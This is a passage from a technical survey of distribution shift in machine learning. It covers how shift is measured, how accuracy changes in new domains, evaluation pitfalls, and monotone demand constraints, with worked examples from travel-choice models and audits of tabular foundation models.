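| £1 and £5 | £0 | 0.67 | £1 |
| £11 and £15 | £10 | 1.03 | £10 |
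| £101 and £105 | £100 | 1.03 | £100 |

This MMD hardly changes once the two sets of fares no longer overlap, so it cannot distinguish a fairly unfamiliar fare from an absurd one. A wider kernel would delay this problem but make small differences harder to detect. The Wasserstein distance keeps growing as the sets move apart, but it depends on the units. Recording fares in pence instead of pounds multiplies it by 100, and with several inputs, the one with the largest numbers can dominate the result.

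Applied to inputs alone, neither measure detects concept shift. Both can also barely change under correlation shift. Ye and colleagues tested them on Colored MNIST, where the link between digit colour and label reverses at test time. The Wasserstein distance was 0.08 with the link fully reversed and 0.06 with no shift, while the MMD was 0.01 and 0.00. This is presumably because the measures compare whole images, and reversing the link changes which digits are red but barely changes how much red there is. When the test digits were blue, a colour absent from training, the MMD rose to 1.00 and the Wasserstein distance to 0.29.

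### Putting numbers on diversity and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues wanted separate figures for the two kinds of shift. Let z stand for features that do not determine the label, with frequency p(z) in training and q(z) in the target domain. Diversity shift is

½ × sum of |p(z) − q(z)|, over features that occur in only one domain

and correlation shift is

½ × sum of √(p(z) q(z)) × [sum over labels y of |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|], over features that occur in both

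The sums become integrals when z is continuous. Both measures run from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either domain.

Suppose students make up half the travellers in each of two cities. In the first city, 80% of students and 20% of other people take the tram. In the second, 20% of students and 80% of other people do. For each group, the probabilities of taking and not taking the tram both change by 0.6, a total of 1.2. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2) = 0.6, and the diversity shift is zero. If 30% of travellers in the second city were tourists and the first city had none, the tourists would contribute ½ × 0.3 = 0.15 to the diversity shift.

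With images, nobody can list the features in advance, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict an image's domain from the image and its label, and keep the eight features that the network computes to do this. They then estimate how common each combination of feature values is in each domain. Combinations with almost no probability in one domain count towards diversity shift, and the others count towards correlation shift. The method needs labels from both domains.

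On Colored MNIST, the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to zero as the reversal disappeared, while diversity shift stayed at zero until the blue digits were added. Most of the other datasets measured also showed mainly one kind of shift. PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, scored 0.81 for diversity and 0.00 for correlation. More surprisingly, ImageNet-V2 scored 0.01 for diversity and 0.49 for correlation, even though its makers tried to repeat the original ImageNet collection process and the two sets look alike. Some estimates are unreliable. The diversity shift between hospitals in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, was 1.07 ± 0.80, although the maximum is 1.

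Ye and colleagues warn that a large shift does not necessarily make a dataset hard. Ordinary training reached 81.5% accuracy on PACS but 63.3% on Office-Home, whose diversity shift was 0.17. Office-Home has 65 classes and PACS has seven, so differences in the task can affect accuracy more than differences in the shift.

### Dividing up a fall in performance

An analyst with some labelled target data can ask a more direct question, namely which part of the shift did the damage. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the rise in average loss between inputs and the input-output rule. The difficulty is that one can compare the rule in two domains only at inputs that occur in both. They therefore define a shared distribution s(x), proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), which is high where both domains have plenty of data. The rise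 in loss is then the sum of three steps:

1. Keep the training domain's rule and move from its inputs to the shared ones.
2. Keep the shared inputs and switch to the target domain's rule.
3. Keep the target's rule and move from the shared inputs to the target's own.

A travel model might err on 10% of short trips and 30% of long ones in its home city, where 90% of trips are short. In a new city, where half the trips are long, it errs on 20% and 40%, so its overall error rises from 12% to 30%. The shared distribution is 79% short trips and 21% long ones. Its overall error would be 14.1% at the home city's error rates and 24.1% at the new city's. Of the 18-percentage-point increase, 2.1 points therefore come from a higher share of trips that were already hard, 10 from a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, and 5.9 from trips that were rare in training.

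Cai and colleagues estimate the shared distribution by training a domain classifier and giving more weight to examples whose origin it can't identify. They concede that the division between the first and third steps is somewhat arbitrary. The second step matters most for choosing a remedy, because reweighting the old data can help when the inputs have changed but can't supply a new rule.

The researchers tested the method on US census records, using models that predicted who had a job. A model trained in West Virginia scored 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The researchers had withheld education from the model, although it differs between the states, and the decomposition attributed a substantial part of the fall to a change in the rule relating inputs to employment. Restoring education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25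 or under. The decomposition attributed most of the loss to changed inputs, and reweighting the existing records raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, there were no older people's records to reweight, but collecting records from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. The researchers had built or chosen these shifts, so the results show that the method gives sensible answers when the cause is known.

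In a less controlled test on satellite images, Cai and colleagues examined a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which learns internal features that a domain classifier cannot tell apart. Compared with ordinary training, DANN lost less accuracy to changes in the features but much more to changes in the relation between features and labels, and it did no better overall. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) similarly reports that the best joint error was much higher on DANN's features than on those of a standard pre-trained network. In terms of the Ben-David bound, reducing the divergence had raised this error, J.

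*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined 172 pairs of training and target distributions from eight tabular datasets. The most common shift was a change in p(y | x), the rule relating inputs to outcomes, although most machine learning research concentrates on changes in the inputs. So for a travel survey, a distance based on fares and journey times may well miss the main source of error.

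### Whether distance predicts the loss of accuracy

Several comparisons have nevertheless found a strong relation. *TabMF* (2026) describes networks that summarise a dataset as a list of numbers, so that one can measure the distance between two datasets' summaries. Across nine tasks from TableShift, a collection of tabular datasets with real shifts, the rank correlation between this distance and the published fall in accuracy was 0.933 for one version and 0.917 for another. *TabMF* acknowledges that nine tasks are too few to show which measure is best, but a correlation this high is unlikely to be chance.

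How well a distance predicts losses in transfer depends heavily on what it compares. *OT on the Map* (2026) used distances related to Wasserstein's to study classifiers moved from one region to another. It scored each classifier against one trained in the target region, to allow for some regions being harder than others. In every dataset, losses were larger when the learned representations of the data were further apart. Geographic distance was a much poorer guide. For example, a neighbouring city with a different transport system may be a worse match than a similar city far away.

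In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested the Ben-David theory on many image classifiers trained by ERM on three collections of domains. The theory did not closely explain which networks did well outside their training domains. Measures based on MMD and on the uncertainty of the networks' predictions explained this better, though no comparable theory supports them.

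A distance measure can even place data from a new domain closer to the training data than held-out data from the original domain. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) measured how far skin-lesion images lay from typical training images in a network's internal features, using the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each feature normally varies. At all 13 saved stages of the networks, images from the new source were closer than held-out images from the original source. In one set of networks, the median squared distance was 8.57 for the new source and 13.50 for the original. An alarm based on this distance would have gone off more often for the original source.

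Other shifts are real but harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives examples from income and hospital-readmission data, and notes that measures of distributional difference have no sign. They show that the inputs have changed, but not whether the new cases are easier or harder.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Distance between inputs is an uncertain guide, so many methods use the model's outputs on the new data instead. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Each method scored every model on the unlabelled test data, and was counted as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between its scores and the models' true accuracies exceeded 0.7. This tests whether a method can pick the best model for a given domain, not whether it can pick the domain where a given model will fail.

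One of the simpler methods, average thresholded confidence (ATC), sets a confidence cut-off on in-domain data so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. If 90% of predictions are above the cut-off in-domain and 70% in the new domain, the predicted accuracy is 70%. Another method uses agreement between different models. A third, COTT, uses the Wasserstein distance between the labels a model predicts on the new data and the true labels in the validation data. The table gives their rank correlations on six of the datasets, and the number of effective methods out of ten.

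| Test data | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificially degraded photographs) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| FMoW (satellite images, new times and regions) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras, new locations) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
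| CheXpert (chest X-rays, one patient group) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

At least half the methods were effective on only eight of the 29 datasets. Earlier studies had mostly used artificially degraded images. Nine of the ten methods were effective on two such datasets, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, but only four were effective on degraded ImageNet photographs and two on a smaller version of that set. Some earlier studies had also compared only models with the same architecture, which often gave correlations above 0.95. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ was easy because its new backgrounds mainly change the inputs, not the rule for labelling them.

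The worst failures came from correlation shift. In CelebA's training photographs most blond people are women, and networks learn to treat being male as evidence against blond hair. On a test set of blond men, they are wrong with high confidence, so a method that relies on confidence overrates them. To check this explanation, Yu and colleagues split PACS by type of object, which produces subgroups without a misleading correlation. Five of the methods then had average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

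COTT has another problem with CelebA, because it assumes that the mix of labels is about the same in the validation and test sets. A perfect model would label everyone in the test set blond, which is far from the validation mix, so COTT would give it a poor score. That would explain why COTT ranked the models in nearly reverse order, so that anyone relying on it would have chosen one of the worst.

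## How errors and irregular responses are measured

A researcher who has labelled data from the new domain can measure a model's error there directly. The simplest measure is the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, but a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a model is better. A model that scores 70% in-domain and 66% out-of-domain has a smaller gap than one that scores 90% and 78%, but it is less accurate in both domains.

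A gap can also arise because the new domain is harder. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Accuracy on the Line*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a later reproduction of it. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 did worse on the reproduction. Classifiers trained only on ImageNet, which should not give an advantage on either set, also did worse, but by less. The gap therefore seems to come partly from training on the original set and partly from harder photographs.

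### Worst-group accuracy and log-likelihood

Average accuracy can hide a very poor result in one group. Suppose a digit's colour matches its label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in three versions of Colored MNIST. A classifier that relied on colour alone would have an average accuracy of 60%, a median of 80%, and a worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the worst version) of 10%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports this pattern for standard training methods, which did well on the first two versions and badly on the third. Adding a training domain in which colour was also reversed brought the worst score much closer to the median. A worst-group score therefore depends on the training domains as well as the method.

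Accuracy also doesn't reflect how confident a model was, only whether the person chose the option it rated most probable. Log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual choices, so confident mistakes lower the score more. If someone takes the bus, the score falls by 0.9 for a model that gave the bus a 40% chance, and by 6.9 for one that gave it a 0.1% chance. If both models rated driving most probable, accuracy counts one error for each.

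In Feng and colleagues' Chicago experiment, the logit's log-likelihood fell from −1426.3 on the random test to −2025.7 on the test with the most expensive car trips, but its accuracy barely changed (71.8% and 72.2%). The harm done by the shift would therefore not show up in accuracy alone. Each test had 2,000 trips, and giving each of the three modes a one-third chance every time would score −2197. An unconstrained neural network scored −1356.1 on the expensive trips, so they were not inherently that unpredictable. Poor probabilities matter to a planner because a mode's forecast share is the average of its predicted probabilities.

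### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted their out-of-domain accuracy against their in-domain accuracy. On many datasets the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern now called accuracy on the line. The line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models tested on one reproduction of CIFAR-10. It explained 98.4% among 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, where accuracy was measured on the worst-performing region of the world. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of in-domain data only moved it along the line.

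The points fit a line best after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy into a position on the standard bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If the line passes through the origin with a slope of 0.7, a model with 84.1% accuracy in-domain will have 75.8% out-of-domain, and one with 97.7% will have 91.9%.

A method that moves a model from the first point to the second raises its out-of-domain accuracy by 16 percentage points, but any other method that improved in-domain accuracy as much would do the same. If a method instead leaves in-domain accuracy at 84.1% and raises out-of-domain accuracy to 80%, the model is 4.2 points above the line, a gap researchers call effective robustness. Both improvements are useful for forecasting in a new city, but only the second is evidence that the method specifically helps with transfer.

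Models can depart from the line that relates accuracy inside the training domain to accuracy outside it. On photographs from wildlife cameras, Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. They suggest that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints may have helped the networks handle unfamiliar cameras. On satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead, pretraining improved both accuracies, but the networks stayed on the same line as those trained from scratch.

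### Why the two accuracies might move together

Miller and colleagues give a simple model that produces a line. The inputs from two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds with spread σ, centred at μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, has an in-domain accuracy whose probit is θ·μ/σ. In the new domain, the first centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, the second moves to the opposite point, and the spread becomes γσ. The probit of the out-of-domain accuracy is then

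(α/γ) × (θ·μ/σ) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ)

The first term is the in-domain probit multiplied by a constant, which gives a line with slope α/γ. The second term is small when there are many inputs, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one.

This argument assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. It can fail if someone chooses the shift to defeat particular models, or if pretraining data contain information about the shift. It also fails if the clouds change shape. Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 test photographs. The line explained 93% of the variation among models when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, but 44% when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel.

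LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, proved related results for linear models trained with weight decay, assuming that only the inputs shift. In the limit of many inputs and examples, and under conditions on the shift, squared errors in the two domains lie on a line. Misclassification rates rise and fall together, but not necessarily along a line. In the simplest case, the training data cover every direction that affects the output, and weight decay shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor a. The errors are then

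in-domain: (1 − a)² × A + noise, out-of-domain: (1 − a)² × B + noise

where A and B are constants, so any change in a moves both errors in the same direction. Different families of models follow different curves, so stronger weight decay may only move a model along its curve, while a different kind of constraint could put it on another one.

### Where the line breaks

The tissue images in Camelyon17 show no such pattern. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. The variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each model, so random seeds alone don't explain it.

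Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a strong positive correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy can be a sign of an unsuitable test. Researchers use many domain generalization benchmarks to test whether a method avoids shortcuts. If a shortcut helped in-domain but hurt out-of-domain, models that relied on it more would score higher in-domain and lower out-of-domain. Salaudeen and colleagues derived conditions under which a shift can expose reliance on shortcuts, and showed that a strong positive correlation should not appear under those conditions. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, identifies one such condition: the link between the shortcut and the label must reverse or become sufficiently weak relative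 to noise.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to show how a test can miss a shortcut. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and a model learned to rely on the tube. Testing it at another hospital would not expose the shortcut if most patients there had already received tubes. Salaudeen and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two standard collections of out-of-domain tests, and found "accuracy on the line" in many of them, meaning that models with higher accuracy in the training domain also tended to have higher accuracy outside it. Ordinary training often does best on such datasets, but this is weak evidence of how well it works in domains where a shortcut fails.

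Another explanation for the line is that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) challenges this. Its search method, OODSelect, found subsets of standard test sets in which models with higher in-domain accuracy had lower out-of-domain accuracy. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test examples. The examples within each subset had recognisable features in common, which suggests that the search did not just find unusual subsets by chance.

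*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant inputs can be enough, even without shortcuts, to produce a negative correlation between accuracy inside and outside the training domain. This is presumably because a model can fit wrong labels only by using inputs unrelated to the right ones.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when networks' accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. An analyst can therefore estimate the accuracy line from unlabelled data. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that when the data contained a spurious correlation, both relations became moon-shaped curves, with agreement above accuracy. Using agreement to estimate accuracy would then give too high a figure.

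### Strong and weak regularity

All of these measures concern error. To measure irregular responses, Feng and colleagues define behavioural regularity as

the share of cases in which (change in probability) / (change in cost) < ε

Feng and colleagues raise the cost of an option slightly, recompute its probability and compare the slope with a threshold, ε. For strong regularity, ε is zero, so the probability must fall. For weak regularity, ε is slightly above zero, so the probability can also stay flat or rise by a negligible amount. In practice, they set the strong threshold slightly below zero, partly to avoid numerical problems.

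Suppose a model predicts how five people will respond when the bus fare rises from £2 to £3, and an analyst uses thresholds of −0.001 and 0.001:

| Traveller | Chance of taking the bus at £2 | Chance at £3 | Slope per £ | Strong test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% | 34% | −0.06 | pass | pass |
| Ben | 25% | 22% | −0.03 | pass | pass |
| Cal | 10% | 10% | 0 | fail | pass |
| Dee | 55% | 55% | 0 | fail | pass |
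| Eve | 30% | 33% | +0.03 | fail | fail |
| **Regularity** | | | | **40%** | **80%** |

Cal's and Dee's demand curves are flat, so they pass only the weak test. If everyone's curve were flat, the model would have 100% weak regularity and 0% strong regularity, and it would be useless for planning a fare increase.

Flat curves occur in trained models. One version of TasteNet, the hybrid of a network and a logit, sets the cost coefficient to zero whenever the network's raw output would make it positive. On the random Chicago test, its weak regularity was 100%, but its strong regularity averaged 42.6% over ten trained copies.

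The strong test can also fail a model that behaves correctly, because a logit's slope approaches zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. With a coefficient of −0.4 per dollar, the slope is −0.0004 for someone with a 99.9% chance of driving, which fails a threshold of −0.001. A logit with a negative cost coefficient can therefore have a strong regularity of 99.8% rather than 100%. Raising the threshold, ε, cannot lower the score, but Feng and colleagues found that the choice of ε generally didn't change how regularity varied with the strength of their penalties, unless ε was well below zero.

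### Audits of pretrained tabular models

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to Mitra, a tabular foundation model, in *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*. Such a model is trained in advance on many tables. It can then predict outcomes in a new table without retraining, by taking that table's labelled rows as part of its input.

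Wang and colleagues split 10,000 London trips at random into training, validation and test sets. They raised one mode's cost by 1% of its observed range and checked whether Mitra's predicted probability for that mode fell. The probability fell in 50.8% of test cases, although Mitra predicted 74.2% of choices correctly, compared with 69.8% for a logit. Like strong regularity, this test counts a flat response as a failure, so the probability did not necessarily rise in the other 49.2%. They suggest that Mitra fails to separate the characteristics of people who choose a mode from their reasons for choosing it. For example, wealthier people may take more expensive trips and also have strong preferences for particular modes.

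Their follow-up, *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026), includes a survey in which 728 people chose among three wearable devices that differed in price, functions and security labelling. TabPFN, another tabular foundation model, responded correctly to a price rise in 40.8% of cases, and Mitra did so in 45.6%. Both predicted about 67% of choices correctly, compared with 62.8% for a logit model. The researchers kept each person's choices together in either the training or the test data, but everyone came from the same survey. Neither audit deliberately shifted the domain, so these models can respond irregularly even within their training domain.

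Individual errors would matter less to a planner if they cancelled out across a population. To check whether they do, the researchers raised each option's cost by 10% and added up the predicted probabilities. In four of 14 tests, the foundation model predicted that the more expensive option would gain share. TabPFN predicted a gain of 4.37 percentage points for one device, while the logit predicted a loss of 4.78. Mitra predicted that driving's share of London trips would rise by 0.98 points. This result is further evidence of the same problem, but the 50.8% figure rests on the first audit alone because the follow-up gives no trip-by-trip rate for Mitra in London.

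A response with the right sign can still be implausibly small. In Swissmetro, a survey of intercity travel in Switzerland, Mitra's response to cost had the right sign in 90.3% of cases. Dividing its response to travel time by its response to cost gives the value of time, which is what a traveller would pay to save an hour. Mitra's median was 0.30 Swiss francs, while published estimates are between 50 and 100. Mitra also gave unavailable options an average probability of 0.2%, which breaks a feasibility rule. Both papers propose an adapter that gives such a model the logit's response to cost.

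### Ways to make a shifted test

How the data are split into training and test sets affects even in-domain scores. Each person in the Swissmetro survey answered nine questions, so a random split of the answers put every test respondent in the training data too. When Wang and colleagues split the data by person instead, Mitra's accuracy fell from 77.7% to 69.8%, while the logit's rose slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%. Most of Mitra's original lead apparently came from having other answers by the same people in the training data.

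The easiest way to make test data that differ from the training data is to sort an existing dataset by one variable and split it, as Feng and colleagues did. In their Chicago data, driving cost at most $11.41 in the training set and between $11.41 and $48.24 in the test set. In London, they split the data at a public transport fare of £2.90. This clearly tests extrapolation to higher prices, but sorting by one variable also changes others, so a poor result is not necessarily due to price. In Chicago, the average time by train rose from 0.60 hours in the training set to 1.77 in the test set, and the average time on foot or by bicycle rose from 0.60 to 3.22 hours.

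Holding out a whole domain is more realistic. Camelyon17 holds out a hospital that stains and photographs tissue differently, and iWildCam holds out cameras with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. Such a test can include changes in the input-output rule, which sorting a single city's trips may miss. However, many things change at once, and results from one hospital may not predict results at the next. Synthetic shifts are easier to control but can be misleading. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that methods that excel on synthetic tasks still leave substantial gaps on the natural shifts in WILDS.

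A researcher can also remove a region from the training data, as Dimitriadis and colleagues did with their wavy surface. They knew the true function, so they could check the model's predictions everywhere in the removed region. However, this only tests whether a model can fill a gap surrounded by training data, and success doesn't guarantee sensible predictions at fares above any in the data.

### Why tuning on the target invalidates a result

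Most training methods have settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty. Suppose someone tries 20 settings that all have a true accuracy of 70% and tests each on 500 trips from the new city. If the chance errors are independent, the best setting will score about 74%. Reporting that score would overstate the method's accuracy by about four points, entirely because of chance.

More test data would reduce this problem but would not make the comparison fair. Someone with labels from the new hospital in Camelyon17 could pick the best of the widely varying models and report 95% accuracy without improving the training method. A hospital without labels could not make the same choice, so the reported accuracy would not apply to it.

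*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting a model. It introduces DomainBed, which compares methods under the same conditions, with seven datasets and three selection rules. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best results on all seven datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* concludes from DomainBed that earlier gains had come largely from inconsistent evaluation. Pretraining can also leak information about the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task requires an unseen test domain but doesn't address pretrained weights, which may come from data resembling that domain.

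Feng and colleagues avoided tuning on the target by taking their validation trips from the cheaper 80% of the data. This is fair, but the settings that work well on cheap trips may not be the best for expensive ones. Where shortcuts do harm, selecting by in-domain accuracy can even favour the model that relies on them most. A researcher with data from several cities can reduce this risk by holding out two cities from training, one for tuning and one for the final test.

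## When a constraint can reduce error in a new domain

A constraint that removes irregular responses may also make predictions more accurate. Statisticians have proved this for one kind of correction, which replaces a completed estimate with the nearest function that satisfies the constraint. The proof's assumptions show where the benefit can disappear in a new domain.

### Projection onto the monotone functions

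Suppose the true demand curve, t, never rises with price. Curves with this property form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them also has the property. Let f be an estimated curve that rises in places. Its projection, g, is the member of the set with the smallest average squared difference from f. Then

average of (g − t)² ≤ average of (f − t)² − average of (f − g)²

so the mean squared error falls by at least the mean squared size of the correction.

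This is because the set is convex, so a small step from g towards t gives another curve in the set, which can't be closer to f than g is. The directions from g to f and from g to t must therefore be at least 90 degrees apart. In the triangle formed by f, g and t, the side opposite this angle is the original error, and its square is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. *Shape-Enforcing Operators for Generic Point and Interval Estimators of Functions* (Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) describes this projection and several other corrections that reduce error. They work on any finished estimate, including one from a neural network.

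In the earlier price example, the network predicts demand of 30% at a price of 6 and 44% at a price of 8. If the two prices count equally, the projection replaces both figures with their average, 37%. Another correction, called rearrangement, sorts the predictions into the right order.

| | Price 6 | Price 8 | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True demand | 27% | 12% | |
| Network | 30% | 44% | 22.7 |
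| Projection | 37% | 37% | 19.0 |
| Rearrangement | 44% | 30% | 17.5 |

Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2008), in *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement*, proved that sorting never increases the average error of an estimate when the true function is monotone. For two prices, this follows from simple algebra, because swapping two predictions that are in the wrong order lowers the total squared error by twice the gap between the predictions times the gap between the true values, which here is 2 × 14 × 15 = 420. The result holds for any sample size and extends to several inputs. Sorting does not reduce the error if the true curve is flat. It does better than projection when the true curve is steep, as in this example, and worse when the curve is nearly flat.

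A constraint reduces error more when the original estimate is more uncertain. Chen and colleagues simulated children's heights from a growth curve fitted to data from India. With 500 children, requiring that average height never falls with age reduced the largest error on the estimated curve from an average of 7.28 centimetres to 5.08. With 37,623 children, it reduced the error only from 0.72 to 0.70, presumably because an estimate from that much data rarely breaks the rule by much.

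Slope penalties and monotone architectures act during training rather than projecting a finished network. They can change predictions that already satisfied the rule, and training may reach a different solution. The theorem gives a reason to expect these methods to help, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Which inputs the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns an average, which depends on how much weight each input gets. In the table, projection cuts the error from 32 to 25 percentage points at a price of 8 but raises it from 3 to 10 at a price of 6. This improves the forecast for a city where the two prices are equally common but worsens it for a city where every ticket costs 6.

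The problem is more serious when the new domain contains inputs that training lacked. In the example, the training prices run from 0 to 6. Projecting the network's curve over that range changes it by less than one percentage point, because the curve breaks the rule only between 5.8 and 6, and only slightly. The predictions of 44% at a price of 8 and 59% at a price of 10 do not change. A penalty evaluated only at the surveyed trips raises the same concern.

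An analyst who expects prices up to 10 can enforce the rule from 0 to 10, and the guarantee then covers that range. This requires no sales data at the higher prices, because the correction uses only the network's own predictions. The analyst has to know which inputs to expect, but not how people will respond to them.

Inputs are harder to list in advance when they are images. In *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021) train a second model to convert an image from one domain's style to another's, for example by changing the staining of a tissue sample. They then require the classifier to give the same output for both versions. They proved that training under such a constraint minimises worst-case error among the classifiers that obey it, provided that the constraint covers every possible domain. The proof assumes that the inputs differ between domains but the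 labelling rule does not. They reported gains of up to 30 percentage points over earlier methods. However, the second model learns its conversions from the training domains, so it may not reproduce variation absent from all of them.

Enforcing a rule where there are no data can still reduce a model's accuracy on the data it has, because the rule restricts the same weights that the model uses to fit them. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) calls such a constraint "extrinsic" and suggests that it may help a network learn. The constraints it studies are symmetries, such as a requirement that rotating an image leaves its label unchanged. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) gives an example where an extrinsic constraint reduces accuracy. It uses four data points, which can be labelled in 16 ways, and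 for two of those labellings a model with the constraint can get at most three points right. This loss of accuracy is probably a smaller concern for large networks, which have many ways to fit the same examples.

### A correct sign leaves the size open

Suppose the analyst does enforce the rule at high prices, by holding the demand curve flat above a price of 5.8. The prediction at a price of 10 is then 29%, which is much closer to the true demand of 5% than the unconstrained network's 59%, but still too high. The law of demand allows this flat curve, but it would also allow one that fell to zero at a price of 6.

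*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes results by the economist Charles Manski, who showed that assuming only that a response is monotone gives upper and lower bounds on it, but not a single value. One of the bounds on the effect of a change is always zero, so the assumption cannot rule out a flat curve. In the price example, if we know demand at 5.8 and know that demand falls as price rises, demand at 10 could be anywhere between 0% and 29%.

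*A Tale of Two Cities* (Bian, Wang and Qi, 2024) uses such bounds to help firms set prices when their sales records don't include every price they might charge. One of its decision rules maximises revenue in the worst case. Another minimises the largest possible regret, which is the revenue lost by not choosing the best price. In simulations and an application to airline tickets, both rules did better than standard methods that learn from past data.

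But the bounds can be too wide to support a sensible decision. Suppose a firm must choose between prices of 5.8 and 20. It earns 1.68 per potential customer at 5.8, and the law of demand implies only that it would earn between 0 and 5.78 at 20. Choosing 20 could therefore cost the firm at most 1.68, while choosing 5.8 could cost it up to 4.10, so a firm following the regret rule chooses 20. True demand at that price is 0.03%, so the firm would earn about 0.006 per potential customer.

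Narrower bounds require an assumption about the size of the effect. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) derives upper and lower limits for a function beyond its data from assumptions about its derivatives. In the price example, if the analyst knew that utility falls by between 0.4 and 0.6 for each unit of price, demand at a price of 10 would lie between 3% and 7%. The training data support a fall of 0.5 per unit at prices up to 5.8, but they can't show that this rate continues at higher prices.

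An assumption about the size of an effect can be wrong in the new domain. In Feng and colleagues' Chicago experiment, the logit model assumes that utility changes at a constant rate with cost, and it predicted choices on the most expensive trips much worse than an unconstrained network did.

### When the rule is false

The projection argument assumes that the true function obeys the rule. If it doesn't, projection can increase the root-mean-square error, but by at most the distance from the true function to its own projection, because projection never moves two functions further apart. A rule that is nearly true can therefore add little error, at least on the inputs used to measure that distance.

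The law of demand has exceptions. Someone choosing between unfamiliar wines may take a higher price as a sign of quality, and a traveller may suspect that a very cheap coach is unreliable. Some buyers want a luxury good partly because it is expensive. A rise in the price of rice can leave a very poor household unable to afford meat, so it eats more rice.

Bian and colleagues state the law with the condition "all else equal", which excludes some apparent exceptions. If a toll clears a congested road, more people may choose to drive on it because the journey is quicker. A model with journey time as an input can hold it fixed while the toll changes. Perceived quality is harder to control for, because the price itself changes it and surveys seldom record it.

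A constraint can also describe correctly how people respond to price and still fit the training data badly. Suppose a hotel charges £200 in busy weeks and sells 90% of its rooms, and charges £100 in quiet weeks and sells 50%. If the model doesn't know the season, its most accurate predictions rise with price. A monotone model, which can't predict higher sales at a higher price, would predict 70% at both prices and be wrong by 20 percentage points each time. If the manager then charges £200 in a quiet week and sells 30% of the rooms, the unconstrained prediction of 90% is 60 points too high, and the constrained one is 40 points too high. The constraint therefore raises error while the hotel keeps its pricing policy and lowers it when the policy changes. If the season were recorded and given to the model, it could fit the original data without breaking the constraint.

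### Choosing the wrong independence constraint

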